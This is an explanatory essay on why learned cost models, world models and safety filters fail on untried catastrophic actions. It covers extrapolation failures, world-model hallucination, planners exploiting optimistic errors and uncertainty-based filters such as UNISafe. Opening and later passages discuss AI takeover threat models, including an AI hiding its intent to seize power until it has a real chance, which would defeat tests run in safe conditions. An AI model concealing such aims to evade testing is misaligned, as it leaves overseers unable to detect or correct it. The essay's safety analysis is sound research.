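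Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. "Before" is the period when an AI could not kill everyone even if it tried, and "After" is the period when it could. They write that making someone mock dictator of a town is a poor test of how that person would behave as dictator of a country, because the townspeople can still take the job away. Developers could trick a weaker AI into believing that it had a chance to seize power, but they would then be testing an AI they could fool. To apply any lesson from Before to After, they would have to rely on an "untested theory" of how minds change in between. This leads to the same regress as before, with the developers' theory in place of the detector.

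Even so, the preface to *AGI Ruin* says that nothing in the essay is about impossibility in principle, and that a century of work with unlimited retries could solve these problems. Yudkowsky's claim is that the necessary assumptions are not yet good enough and that nobody will get to correct them. Whether he is right depends on how good such assumptions can be.

### First reply: the world has structure

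Possible worlds do not all deserve equal weight. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that real datasets compress very well, whereas almost no dataset drawn at random from all possible datasets would compress much. It also reports that modern neural networks are biased toward patterns with short descriptions, so they suit real data better than the no free lunch theorems might suggest. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, had already argued that a single universal bias toward simplicity could work in every interesting domain.

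With this preference, the learner predicts that the last button on the panel lights a lamp, because "every button lights a lamp" is a shorter description than "every button lights a lamp except the last, which releases the coolant". The prediction is right in world A and disastrous in world B. A preference for simple patterns helps an agent foresee a catastrophe that follows from a general rule. For example, a robot that has watched many small objects fall off tables can apply the same rule to itself at the edge of a cliff. But if the catastrophe is an exception to the rule, the preference makes the learner more confident that nothing will go wrong.

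A simple rule can also have an enormous amount of evidence behind it and still fail outside the range where people have tested it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions in a thousand areas but would misdirect a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only early warnings were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury.

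Richer assumptions do better than a preference for simplicity alone. If the last button had a red cover, most people would hesitate, because they know what red covers mean on other panels. That knowledge comes from other people's data, so richer assumptions work well for hazards recorded elsewhere. They also work for new combinations of familiar elements, provided the combination follows the same rules as its parts. For an unprecedented hazard, a preference for familiar patterns tends to produce false reassurance.

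### Second reply: causal models transfer

Some knowledge, such as a causal model, carries over to new situations better than a list of past correlations. A causal model describes which variables directly influence which others, and how. We can therefore use it to predict the effects of an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value.

An agent watches a boiler whose pressure is high 10% of the time, with a gauge whose needle is high exactly when the pressure is. It can learn these frequencies perfectly just by watching, but they don't tell it what would happen if it held the needle down. If the pressure moves the needle, the pressure would still be high 10% of the time, but if the needle somehow controls the pressure, the pressure would never be high. The records fit both possibilities, so the agent again cannot tell which of two worlds it is in. According to the causal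 hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, observation alone is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

Here, however, the agent can safely push the needle while the boiler is cold and see whether the pressure changes. Once it finds that the pressure stays the same, it can predict that holding the needle down will not make a hot boiler safe, without trying it on one. The prediction still assumes that the gauge works the same way at high pressure, but this is much narrower than assuming that the future will generally resemble the past.

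Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that causal knowledge is both sufficient and necessary for making good decisions across a large family of changes to an environment's mechanisms. Given a causal model that includes all common causes, one can work out the best policy after any such change. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the loss in expected utility grows in proportion to the error. Conversely, if an agent makes near-optimal choices after every change in the family, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model from its choices. They compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

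The theorem describes what a robust agent must have learned, but it does not show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt stress that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. They assume that the agent knows which change has happened and that the change affects variables already in the model, so their framework does not cover adding a new variable. They also consider only tasks in which the agent's decision has no effect on its environment. This excludes Markov decision processes, although they expect the result to extend to those processes. An error proportional to ε may still matter when the potential harm is large. If a catastrophe would do a million times as much harm as an action does good, misjudging its probability by one in a million is enough to cancel the action's benefit.

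Later work deals with agents that do act on their environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to recover a model of the environment from an agent that succeeds at a wide range of long sequences of goals. Myopic agents, which care only about the next step, are an exception because they can act optimally without learning how actions change the world.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that no agent of a common type can be reliable on every goal unless it is optimal. If it is not optimal, its failure rate will exceed any given level below 100% on some long enough goal. They propose certifying an agent's knowledge one transition at a time instead. This method is poorly suited to catastrophes because it assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other with certainty, which rules out irreversible harm. The algorithm also requires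 the true probability of the transition as an input, which nobody knows for a catastrophe.

There is some evidence that networks learn models of this kind without being explicitly trained to. Richens and Everitt discuss a network that Li and colleagues (2022) trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board. When Li and colleagues altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training data.

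Good causal knowledge still fails sometimes. NASA's Mars Observer probe launched in September 1992 and stopped communicating three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best available explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. In a later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky notes that the engineers knew all the relevant physics and had learned from earlier probes. That knowledge got the mission most of the way to Mars, but it was not reliable enough, and no test chamber on Earth could have reproduced the conditions.

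The explosion was a recombined hazard, since leaks, vapours and engine restarts were all familiar. Causal models are the most promising tool for such hazards, but the loss of the probe shows that someone can know every mechanism and still miss a dangerous combination. Causal models also help with hazards recorded elsewhere, if the agent knows which mechanisms differ between that setting and its own. They do not help with an unprecedented hazard that depends on a variable the model lacks, such as the invented liquid that burns under a lidar.

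### Third reply: different disasters have similar consequences

A predictor may not need an example of each disaster if many disasters end in the same way. People break their wrists falling off ladders, slipping on ice and tripping over loose carpets, and a cost model that has learned what an injured person looks like can recognise the injury whatever caused it. This weakens the inference that a predictor with no example of a catastrophe has no knowledge of the harm. In the panel example, records of people scalded in other accidents would be enough for the robot to rate a cloud of escaping steam as bad.

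Loss of control is a still more general sign of danger. An agent can predict whether it will be able to return to a familiar state without knowing what might go wrong if it can't. This test correctly identifies the danger for a robot above a pit, but it is a crude test for harm in general. It would flag breaking an egg, which is irreversible but usually fine, and it could miss cases like the Cruise car, which was under its software's control as it dragged a pedestrian along the road.

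Shared consequences help an agent judge an outcome much more than they help it predict one. A cost model that knows about fires would correctly rate a burning car as terrible, but the car will still drive into the lidar-sensitive liquid if its world model predicts an ordinary splash. The reply therefore works for hazards recorded elsewhere and recombined hazards whenever the world model can predict what they lead to. For unprecedented hazards, it shows only that the agent could judge the outcome, and only if the harm takes a familiar form.

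The same idea appears in the debate about advanced AI, where small failures might teach developers how to prevent large ones. On the web forum LessWrong, one commenter on *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* expects misbehaviour to grow in scale from one generation of models to the next, so that developers only ever have to generalise from failures they have already seen to slightly worse ones. Another accepts that the safe and lethal regimes differ, but thinks they may be alike in the relevant respects, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

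Their opponents reply that the last step is unlike the earlier ones because an AI has a real opportunity to take over only at that step, and an AI that intends to do so has good reason to hide it until then. If they are right, the small failures developers observe come disproportionately from systems that are not hiding anything. Even if those failures have consequences similar to those of a takeover, they are little help in predicting one when the warning signs are missing.

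One commenter on *Irretrievability* says the whole dispute is about how much of what people learn in safe conditions transfers to dangerous ones. The two-worlds proof cannot settle that question, because it holds however closely the safe cases resemble the lethal one.

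## How cost models and world models go wrong outside their data

When the data don't show whether an untried action is safe, a model's prediction depends on its assumptions. Most cost models and world models are now neural networks, and nobody writes down their assumptions. Many of these assumptions follow from the network's architecture and training, so researchers discover them by training networks on one range of inputs and examining their predictions on another.

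### Straight lines and constants

A basic neural network passes numbers through layers of units, each of which applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of its inputs. With the common ReLU function, a unit outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit's response has two straight pieces joined at a corner, so the network's output also consists of straight pieces and continues in a straight line indefinitely beyond the last corner.

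Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that their networks' predictions became nearly linear along directions leading away from the origin almost as soon as the input left the training range. Straight lines fitted to these predictions always explained more than 99% of the variation. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, and could extrapolate linear functions only if the training examples covered every direction. Errors on linear functions were much larger when one input never varied or when some inputs had only one sign.

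The last result is relevant to hazards that combine familiar conditions in new ways. Suppose the cost of a drive is speed plus slipperiness, and all the recorded driving on ice was slow. A ReLU network can represent this rule exactly, but it may still predict the wrong cost for fast driving on ice because the data contain no examples of it. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about photographs in which camels appear only in deserts.

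Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, compared networks built from several kinds of unit on the function x², training on values from −3 to 3 and testing up to 6. Beyond x = 3, the ReLU network roughly followed the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. Sigmoid units level off at both ends, and so did the network built from them, at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Of 15 networks built from GELU units, which are standard in transformers, 14 rose in straight lines on both sides, even though a single GELU unit is flat on one side. One of them predicted about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

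In networks with very many inputs, such as image classifiers, predictions often move towards a single constant instead as the inputs become less familiar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found this pattern across eight datasets in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. The constant was usually close to the best guess possible without looking at the input. Each layer of a network multiplies its features by weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that match the weights poorly, so the product shrinks from layer to layer and the biases determine the output. The pattern has exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network.

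Rocha and colleagues argue that both findings are correct in their own settings. Predictions typically follow a straight line in networks with few inputs, an unbounded output and no normalisation (a step that keeps internal values in a fixed range). They typically settle to a constant if the output is bounded, or if normalisation or a large number of inputs keeps the features small. Rocha and colleagues consider the constant more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling number than an extreme one.

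For a cost model, the value of that constant depends on the labels. If 2 in every 1,000 training states are failures, the best guess that ignores the scene is a 0.2% chance of failure, and a model that predicts probabilities will drift towards 0.2% in a scene unlike anything in its data. With no recorded failures, it will drift towards zero. The fear model from *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* learned from equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, so it should drift towards 50%. The classifier in the Skittles experiment has no single best constant, because every score between −δ and δ gives the same total loss of 2δ. Whether it classifies an unfamiliar scene as safe therefore depends largely on chance.

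Designers can also choose the constant that a model's predictions drift towards on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues trained image classifiers to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5 on average, so the best constant prediction favours abstaining. The classifiers therefore abstained more often on unfamiliar images.

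### A curve and a cliff

Suppose the true cost of an action of size x is x², and the agent has only seen values of x up to 1. The curve's slope at x = 1 is 2, so a network that continues in a straight line from there predicts 2x − 1. At x = 3 it predicts 5, while the true cost is 9. The prediction is too low, but it still rises with x, so an agent that only ranks actions by cost will rank them correctly.

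An agent that weighs cost against reward may go too far when its model underestimates cost outside its data. Suppose the true cost of x is x², but the model predicts 2x − 1 beyond x = 1. If each unit of x earns 3, the true net value is 3x − x², which peaks at x = 1.5 and turns negative beyond x = 3. The model's predicted net value beyond x = 1 is 3x − (2x − 1) = x + 1, which rises without limit. At x = 10, the model predicts 11, but the agent gets −70. A fixed limit on cost also goes wrong, though less badly. To keep the true cost below 8, the agent should stop at about x = 2.8, but the predicted cost stays below 8 until x = 4.5.

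A network that predicts a constant outside its training data does worse than one that extrapolates in a straight line. If the training values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the constant is the average cost, 1/3, and the network predicts a lower cost for an action of size 3 than for one of size 1.

If the cost is instead zero up to a cliff edge at x = 2 and 100 beyond it, every cost recorded up to x = 1 is zero. The straight-line and constant extrapolations therefore both give zero past the edge. More data, even up to x = 1.99, would only reinforce this pattern.

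Rocha and colleagues name two conditions for correct extrapolation. The network must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the data must single that function out from the others it can represent. The curve fails the first condition, because a ReLU network cannot represent x² exactly, however much data it has. The cliff fails the second, because the network could represent a very steep ramp at the cliff edge, but nothing in the data shows where the ramp begins. In their own example, a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth does not reproduce the other 47. A warning does not need an exact prediction, though. A careful agent may stop if the model predicts 5 when the true value is 9, but a prediction of 0 when the true value is 100 will never stop it.

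A different choice of inputs can sometimes turn a sudden jump in cost into a gradual rise. For a robot near a ledge, the cost is zero at every position up to the edge, but it may rise gradually as a function of how far the robot is about to fall. The energy of the impact is proportional to the height, so harmless drops of 2, 5 and 10 centimetres suggest a line that a ReLU network can continue. (If the input were impact speed v, the energy would be ½mv², and the network would underestimate the energy of faster impacts, just as it does for x².) Real damage doesn't always rise so smoothly. If a casing survives every drop up to a metre and then cracks, the cost jumps suddenly even as a function of height.

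*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates the general point with a sine wave. A network trained on x between −π and π has no training data at x = 10. If its inputs are sin x and cos x instead of x, every value of x maps to the same circle, and the point for x = 10 lies between points already in the data. Choosing these inputs requires knowing that the pattern repeats, and the paper also shows that when noise dominates, no test inside the training range can tell rival candidates apart. In the robot's case, the world model also has to predict the fall before the cost model can score it.

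### The car that reappears

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car that has to stay out of a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The world model learned from the car's steering and images of the scene, but its training data included no drives into the rectangle. When the model predicted such a drive, it failed as soon as the car was inside, and the next predicted image showed the car in a safe place outside the rectangle.

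This error does more damage than a blurred or garbled image would. The safety critic satisfies V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }. Take a car that is about to hit the grey circle, a hazard in the training data. Its current score ℓ(z) is 1, but every ordinary action leads to a state with the value −1, so its own value should be −1. But suppose one action steers into the purple rectangle, a hazard the data don't contain, and the model predicts that the car will reappear in a state with the value 2. The maximum is then 2 and the car's value is min(1, 2) = 1, so the filter detects no danger and treats the unseen hazard as an escape from the familiar one. Seo and colleagues warn that such optimistic predictions can stop a filter from preventing even known failures.

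The predicted latent state puts the car back in a familiar place, so checking whether that state looks unfamiliar does not help. Seo and colleagues therefore base their UNISafe filter on uncertainty about the transition from the current state and action to the next state.

### Rollouts drawn back to familiar states

The reappearing car may reflect a more general tendency. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied the type of latent world model used by Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from imagined rollouts. They trained it on four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. They also trained five small networks to predict the next latent state and used the disagreement between them as a standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. Then they started 50-step rollouts from the most and the least familiar states, ran the same actions in the simulator,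 and compared the predicted body positions with the true ones.

The error grew during rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar states, but the uncertainty did not. It stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states, and in those from unfamiliar states it began high and soon fell to the same low level, even though the predictions were getting worse. Plots suggest that this happened because rollouts from both kinds of state tended to bend back towards regions of the latent space that the training data cover well, where the five networks agree.

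Berger and colleagues call the evidence from the plots an observation, not a definitive finding. The measurements of error and uncertainty are firmer because they come from 500 rollouts per setting, across four tasks and two versions of the model. Berger and colleagues also looked at a model that predicts joint positions and speeds directly, without a latent space. Its unfamiliar rollouts became unstable and its uncertainty rose, so anyone monitoring it would have noticed. The researchers suspect that the attraction comes from how these latent spaces are learned, and that better uncertainty estimates alone will not remove it.

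A rollout that should end in a wreck may therefore end in an ordinary scene, which the cost model correctly scores as safe.

Predictors can also agree on a wrong prediction from the first step. Cao and Bansal had a simulated car drive over a slippery patch that made it 1.5 times as fast. The world model had learned from 1,500 drives without the patch. An ensemble of predictors like the one Berger and colleagues used gave no alarm before the car hit an obstacle, and its disagreement was no higher inside the patch than outside. The predictors had all learned the same rule about speed and were wrong about the patch in the same way. The gap between the predicted and observed latent state rose sharply as the car entered the patch, but this gap can be measured only once the car is on the patch.

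### Which stage hallucinates

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) define a hallucination as a rollout that looks fluent and plausible but departs from what would really happen. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks, from robot arms to Atari games, and held out 10 more. They traced the model's errors to three places.

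Some errors are present before the model predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, the encoder and decoder reproduced the agent and the goal in the right positions but drew the walls of a maze from the training data, so any plan would start from the wrong walls. Other errors arise when the dynamics model ignores the action and predicts much the same future whatever the agent does. Hansen and Wang detect this by shuffling the actions between examples and checking whether the predictions get worse. A safety critic built on such a model could not distinguish braking from accelerating. The remaining errors appear in longer rollouts, where the model starts to predict physically impossible events, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

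They also devised three warning signals that need no labels:

- One decodes the predicted latent state into an image, encodes the image again, and measures how far the result has moved.
- One measures how much the prediction shifts during the last stages of its own computation.
- One repeats the prediction with different random numbers and measures the spread.

On 9,000 sequences held back from the training tasks, each signal's correlation with rollout error had a magnitude of about 0.8. This is a good result for typical errors but weaker evidence about rare hazards, because the error measures the quality of the whole image, and a small obstacle that vanishes from a large scene changes the image very little. A car that has reappeared in a familiar place would probably also survive the decoding and re-encoding intact.

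Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination comes mainly from missing data, and they tested several ways of supplying it. They collected 50 recordings for each of the 10 new tasks and retrained the model on these and recordings from 10 familiar tasks. In the table, image quality is in decibels, and an increase of 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error. Rollout quality is the gain over repeating the last image. The task score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

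| Source of the new recordings | Image quality | Rollout quality | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | 34.7 | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.8 | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Seeking out likely hallucinations | 36.1 | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 35.9 | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.1 | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these | 37.9 | +4.0 | 0.390 |

In the row for doing nothing, looking at the new scenes without acting repaired most of the model's perception errors. It did not make the model useful for choosing actions, and the task score fell, although each score rests on only three attempts per task. By looking at a cliff from a safe distance, an agent can learn to draw it correctly, but not what happens to a robot that drives over the edge. The method of seeking out likely hallucinations sends the agent where its model is worst, which is efficient in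 a simulator but unacceptable where a mistake could be fatal.

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and corrects its predictions as they are made. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network on real transitions to estimate whether a predicted state could follow from the present one. This test should catch errors such as a car jumping across the map. Given one accurate and one inaccurate prediction, the network scored the inaccurate one worse about 80% of the time in one navigation task and 69% in another. Using it to correct predictions reduced single-step error by only 6.4% and 3.0%, respectively.

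They attribute the small gain to a limit that applies to any such method. A corrector can pull back a prediction of a state that could not occur, but part of the error comes from predicting states that could occur and will not. If a car might either stop short of a wall or hit it, and the model predicts the wrong outcome, the prediction still looks valid in every respect, so a corrector cannot detect the error.

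### When the encoder leaves the danger out

All these checks work on the latent state, so they can detect only what the encoder has kept. Mootz and colleagues found that a world model's encoder had dropped a plainly visible block from a maze. This can happen because the model is trained to predict the next latent state, which the encoder itself computes from the next image. If the encoder leaves out the block, it is missing from both the prediction and the target, so the omission adds to the prediction error only when the ball hits the block and changes course.

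An uncertainty estimate computed from the latent state must give the same output for two scenes that share that state, and so must a safety critic. Mootz and colleagues call a latent state contaminated for an action if the action is safe in one of its scenes and dangerous in another. A safety filter based only on the latent state cannot classify the action correctly in both scenes.

Two images almost never have exactly the same latent state, so the overlap is measured as the fraction of safe steps that share a cell of similar steps with a hazard. Suppose one cell holds 6 safe steps and no hazard, another holds 3 safe steps and 1 hazard, and a third holds 1 safe step and 4 hazards. The overlap is 40%, because 4 of the 10 safe steps are in cells that contain a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no hazard must refuse those 4 safe steps, but it can accept the other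 6.

The overlap depends on how finely the latent states are grouped. The earlier table uses 100 groups. With 200 smaller groups, the overlap fell to 84–86% for the finished world model and 37% for the separate encoder trained on safety labels. If every step had its own group, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so comparisons make sense only at the same resolution. The separate encoder did much better, with far less overlap, at each resolution.

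The 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position give more direct evidence. In the finished world model, the two latent states of a pair were about 80,000 times closer together than those of scenes from different pairs. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training lowered this ratio to about 90, and using the separate encoder lowered it to nearly 1. The filter on the finished world model refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, where it would have let the ball hit the block.

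In the navigation test, this blindness made the filter less safe around the block and more likely to stop the planner short of its goal. The planner halted without reaching the goal or colliding in 61% of the episodes with a reachable goal, compared with 22% for the filter on the separate encoder. With a reference filter that read the block's true position from the simulator, the planner reached 74% of the goals, barely more than with the filter on the separate encoder. A second encoder can still recover only what the camera shows, so neither encoder could have detected the slippery patch in Cao and Bansal's test if the patch looked like the rest of the floor.

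### Laws or remembered cases

A model that has learned a physical law can apply it at speeds and in places missing from its data, while a model that has stored many cases can only match a new situation to the nearest one. The two models may be impossible to tell apart inside the training range.

A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed. If the data stop at 100 km/h, a model that has learned this law predicts that a car at 150 km/h needs 2.25 times the distance it needs at 100 km/h. A model that extends the curve in a straight line, using its slope at 100 km/h, predicts 2 times the distance, about 89% of the correct value. A model that copies the nearest case predicts the same distance as at 100 km/h, about 44% of the correct value.

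Many researchers hope to use video generators as world models. According to *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), however, evaluations by Bingyi Kang and colleagues in 2025 and by Huberman and colleagues in 2026 found that larger models still failed to extrapolate basic mechanics and instead mimicked the nearest training example. *PhysWeep* (2026) describes the same behaviour and treats it as a hypothesis to test on current generators. *World Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that objects in generated videos generally fall and collide as they should, but that the models do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints.

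*The Invisible Hand of Physics* also shows that a simple readout of a video model's internal states can reveal whether a scene is physically plausible, even when the model's generated video breaks the same physical laws. A monitor that reads these states might be able to reject impossible rollouts, but it could not predict what would actually happen.

Some models trained on sequences of numbers have also predicted well without learning the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the orbits of planets, which it learned to predict very accurately. They then had it work out forces from a small amount of further data, and the formula that best described its answers was a nonsensical law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares this with how Kepler described the shape of the orbits and Newton later explained them. It reports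 that even a model about the size of GPT-2, an early language model, did not learn the forces when trained on up to 20 billion tokens (units of data). A model that captures only the shape of the orbits can predict them accurately for years and then fail on the first event that changes them, such as a close pass by another body.

The Othello network described earlier developed a usable internal model of its board, so training on prediction can produce such a model, but evidently not reliably. In newer designs, researchers try to build one in. *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) introduced the first video world model to extrapolate learned dynamics beyond its training data.

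Even a model that has learned each law separately may fail to link them. The benchmark *Apple-π* (2026) tests video models on gravity, momentum and inertia, and also on scenes where one law takes over from another. The models generally did worse on the combined scenes because they often failed to carry the speed, direction and position from the end of one phase into the start of the next. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the laws are the same. This is a bad sign for predicting recombined hazards such as the Cruise crash, where the danger depended on carrying one fact, that a person was under the car, from the collision into the manoeuvre that followed.

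### Why a planner seeks out optimistic errors

A planner makes these errors much more likely to matter than if the agent came across them by chance, because it compares many actions and picks the one with the best predicted result.

Suppose 100 actions are all worth 0, and the model's estimates of their value are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5, so the planner will pick an action that looks worth 2.5 but is worth 0. Underestimates don't balance this out, because the planner passes over actions that look worse than they are.

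The effect is stronger when errors are rare but serious. Suppose that for one action sequence in a thousand, the model predicts a safe outcome with high reward when the real outcome would be a disaster. An agent acting at random would pick such a sequence 0.1% of the time. The planner in the maze experiment of Mootz and colleagues samples 300 sequences at once, which gives it a 26% chance of including at least one. If the false prediction looks better than all the accurate ones, the planner chooses that sequence. Many planners, including this one, then draw more samples close to the best they have found, so they search around the error more thoroughly than anywhere else.

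A learned policy also exploits the model's errors, but more slowly. When it trains on imagined rollouts, each update makes it more likely to repeat whatever the model rewarded. Berger and colleagues found that their imagined rollouts consistently predicted more reward than the simulator gave for the same actions. They attribute this to the attraction towards familiar states, where the agent tended to be doing well. Exploitation may also have contributed, because the policy had learned inside the same kind of model, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

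Safety critics are also vulnerable to errors in the world model. The "max over a" in the safety equation searches for the action with the best predicted outcome, and the backup policy learns to take that action. If the model predicts an escape route that doesn't exist, training rewards the backup policy for finding it. When the planner and the filter use the same world model, the filter may also fail to catch the planner's mistake, since both rely on the same false prediction.

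In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent corrects an overly optimistic prediction by trying the action and observing the result. It can't do this safely when the action may cause a catastrophe. But the same optimisation that leads the agent to choose overrated actions can be used in an automated search for the model's errors, which can find some of them before the agent acts.

Selection also undermines guarantees based on recorded data. In the maze experiment, the 2% limit on accepted hazards held in the test data. But those hazards came from random actions, and the guarantee assumes that new hazards come from the same source. A planner violates this assumption because it selects actions that the model rates highly. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to such actions for future work.

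## Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

A robot that cannot judge whether an untried action is harmful can still refuse it for being unfamiliar. The robot then only has to detect that its world model lacks the data to predict what will happen, rather than recognise a catastrophe, and recordings of ordinary, harmless behaviour may be enough for that. This avoids the circularity only if the model cannot predict the outcomes of most catastrophic actions but can predict the outcomes of most actions the robot needs.

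Hans and colleagues used a version of this idea in 2008, when their backup policy steered the gas turbine from unfamiliar states back to familiar ones. The idea later became common in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from fixed recordings. Two methods from 2020, MOReL and MOPO, train several models on the same recordings to estimate how uncertain their predictions are. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) describes MOReL as ending an imagined rollout in a penalty state once the predictions become too uncertain, and MOPO as subtracting the uncertainty from the reward.

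### Disagreement as a kind of failure

Seo and colleagues built the idea into a safety filter, UNISafe. After training a world model, they train an ensemble of small networks, ten for a simulated car and five for a robot arm. Each network starts from different random weights and learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. Training pulls the networks towards the same prediction where recordings are plentiful, but they tend to disagree where there are none because little constrains their predictions.

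Each network predicts a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, and the uncertainty of a step is

u = H(average of the predicted curves) − average of H(each predicted curve),

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Suppose two networks predict where a braking car will stop, and their means are 4 metres apart. If each curve has a standard deviation of 1 metre, the curves barely overlap and u is about 0.68, close to the limit of 0.69 that it approaches as they move further apart. If each has a standard deviation of 4 metres, u is only about 0.12. In that case both networks predict that the stopping place is largely random, and the gap between their means matters little. The subtraction therefore separates a lack of knowledge from randomness in the world.

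The filter then replaces the classifier's score ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where u is the uncertainty of the step that led to z, ε is the highest uncertainty the filter tolerates, and κ is a positive constant. The rest of the safety equation stays the same. Take the car that is about to hit the grey circle, for which the world model imagines an escape through the purple rectangle into a state with the value 2. With κ = 1, ε = 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.9 for that step, the imagined refuge gets a value of at most −0.4. The false escape no longer counts as safe, so the filter reacts to the circle again. If even the backup action has an uncertainty above ε, the robot should stop and ask for human help.

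### Tests with few failures or none

Seo and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to stay out of two strips at opposite edges of a map. The world model and the ensemble learned from 1,000 safe drives, none of which entered the strips. The resulting critic reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94 against the exact answer, recognising 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones. When they raised the threshold ε by 0.3, the critic recognised only 43% of the unsafe states.

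This test was as favourable as possible because the forbidden strips were exactly the places the recorded drives had left out. In another test, with a round obstacle in the middle of the map, the area beyond the map's edges was also unfamiliar but harmless. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there, which would otherwise have penalised the car for successfully avoiding the obstacle. This correction relied on outside knowledge that the ensemble could not have supplied.

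The obstacle test also shows how much a few failures help. The data always included 1,000 expert drives that stayed clear of danger, plus varying numbers of random drives, some of which hit the obstacle. The last two columns of the table give the critic's balanced accuracy.

| Random drives added | Share of data showing a failure | Ordinary filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
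| 10 | 0.4% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 6.7% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With no failure data, the ordinary filter did no better than chance, while UNISafe did fairly well. Ten random drives got UNISafe most of the way to its best result, and with 500 the uncertainty term no longer made a difference. Unfamiliarity is a useful substitute for failure data in this task, but even a few real failures improve on it.

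The advantage was smaller in a harder task, in which a simulated arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The arm failed in 41% of 1,000 trials without a filter, 30% with the ordinary filter and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe left 8% of trials unfinished, compared with 1% for the ordinary filter, so the drop in failures came more from unfinished trials than from additional successes. A version of UNISafe that learned only from successful attempts, and so had to treat every failure as unfamiliar, failed in 28% of trials, hardly better than the ordinary filter. But it was trained on half as much data, 1,500 recordings instead of 3,000, so the lack of failures in its data may not explain all of the difference from the full version.

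Seo and colleagues also trained a policy for this task with the older method of subtracting the uncertainty from the reward. It failed in 63% of trials. Adding the UNISafe filter to the same policy cut this to 26%, with a third of the trials unfinished. The filter probably helped because it uses the lowest safety margin along a trajectory, which rewards cannot raise, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh an uncertainty penalty.

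The hardware test used Jenga, in which a player pulls a block out of a wooden tower and places it on top. The team recorded 720 attempts with a real robot arm. Of these, 90 failed, but they didn't include most of the ways a tower can fall. The team then replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down. It fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with UNISafe. Because all 50 sequences had originally ended in failure, the results don't measure how often UNISafe would interfere with a good move. However, a human operator could still tilt and extract blocks while UNISafe was running.

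UNISafe halted when the scene looked very different but kept working when the target block changed colour, without anyone having to specify that colour is unimportant. A useful detector should similarly treat a blue lorry as familiar after observing only red ones. However, the tower always had the same arrangement of blocks, and the filter could only respond to a different arrangement by stopping.

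### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration. Suppose 99 scores come from held-out cases and a new case comes from the same source. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being among the top five. This holds for any shape of distribution, as long as the new case and the old ones are interchangeable.

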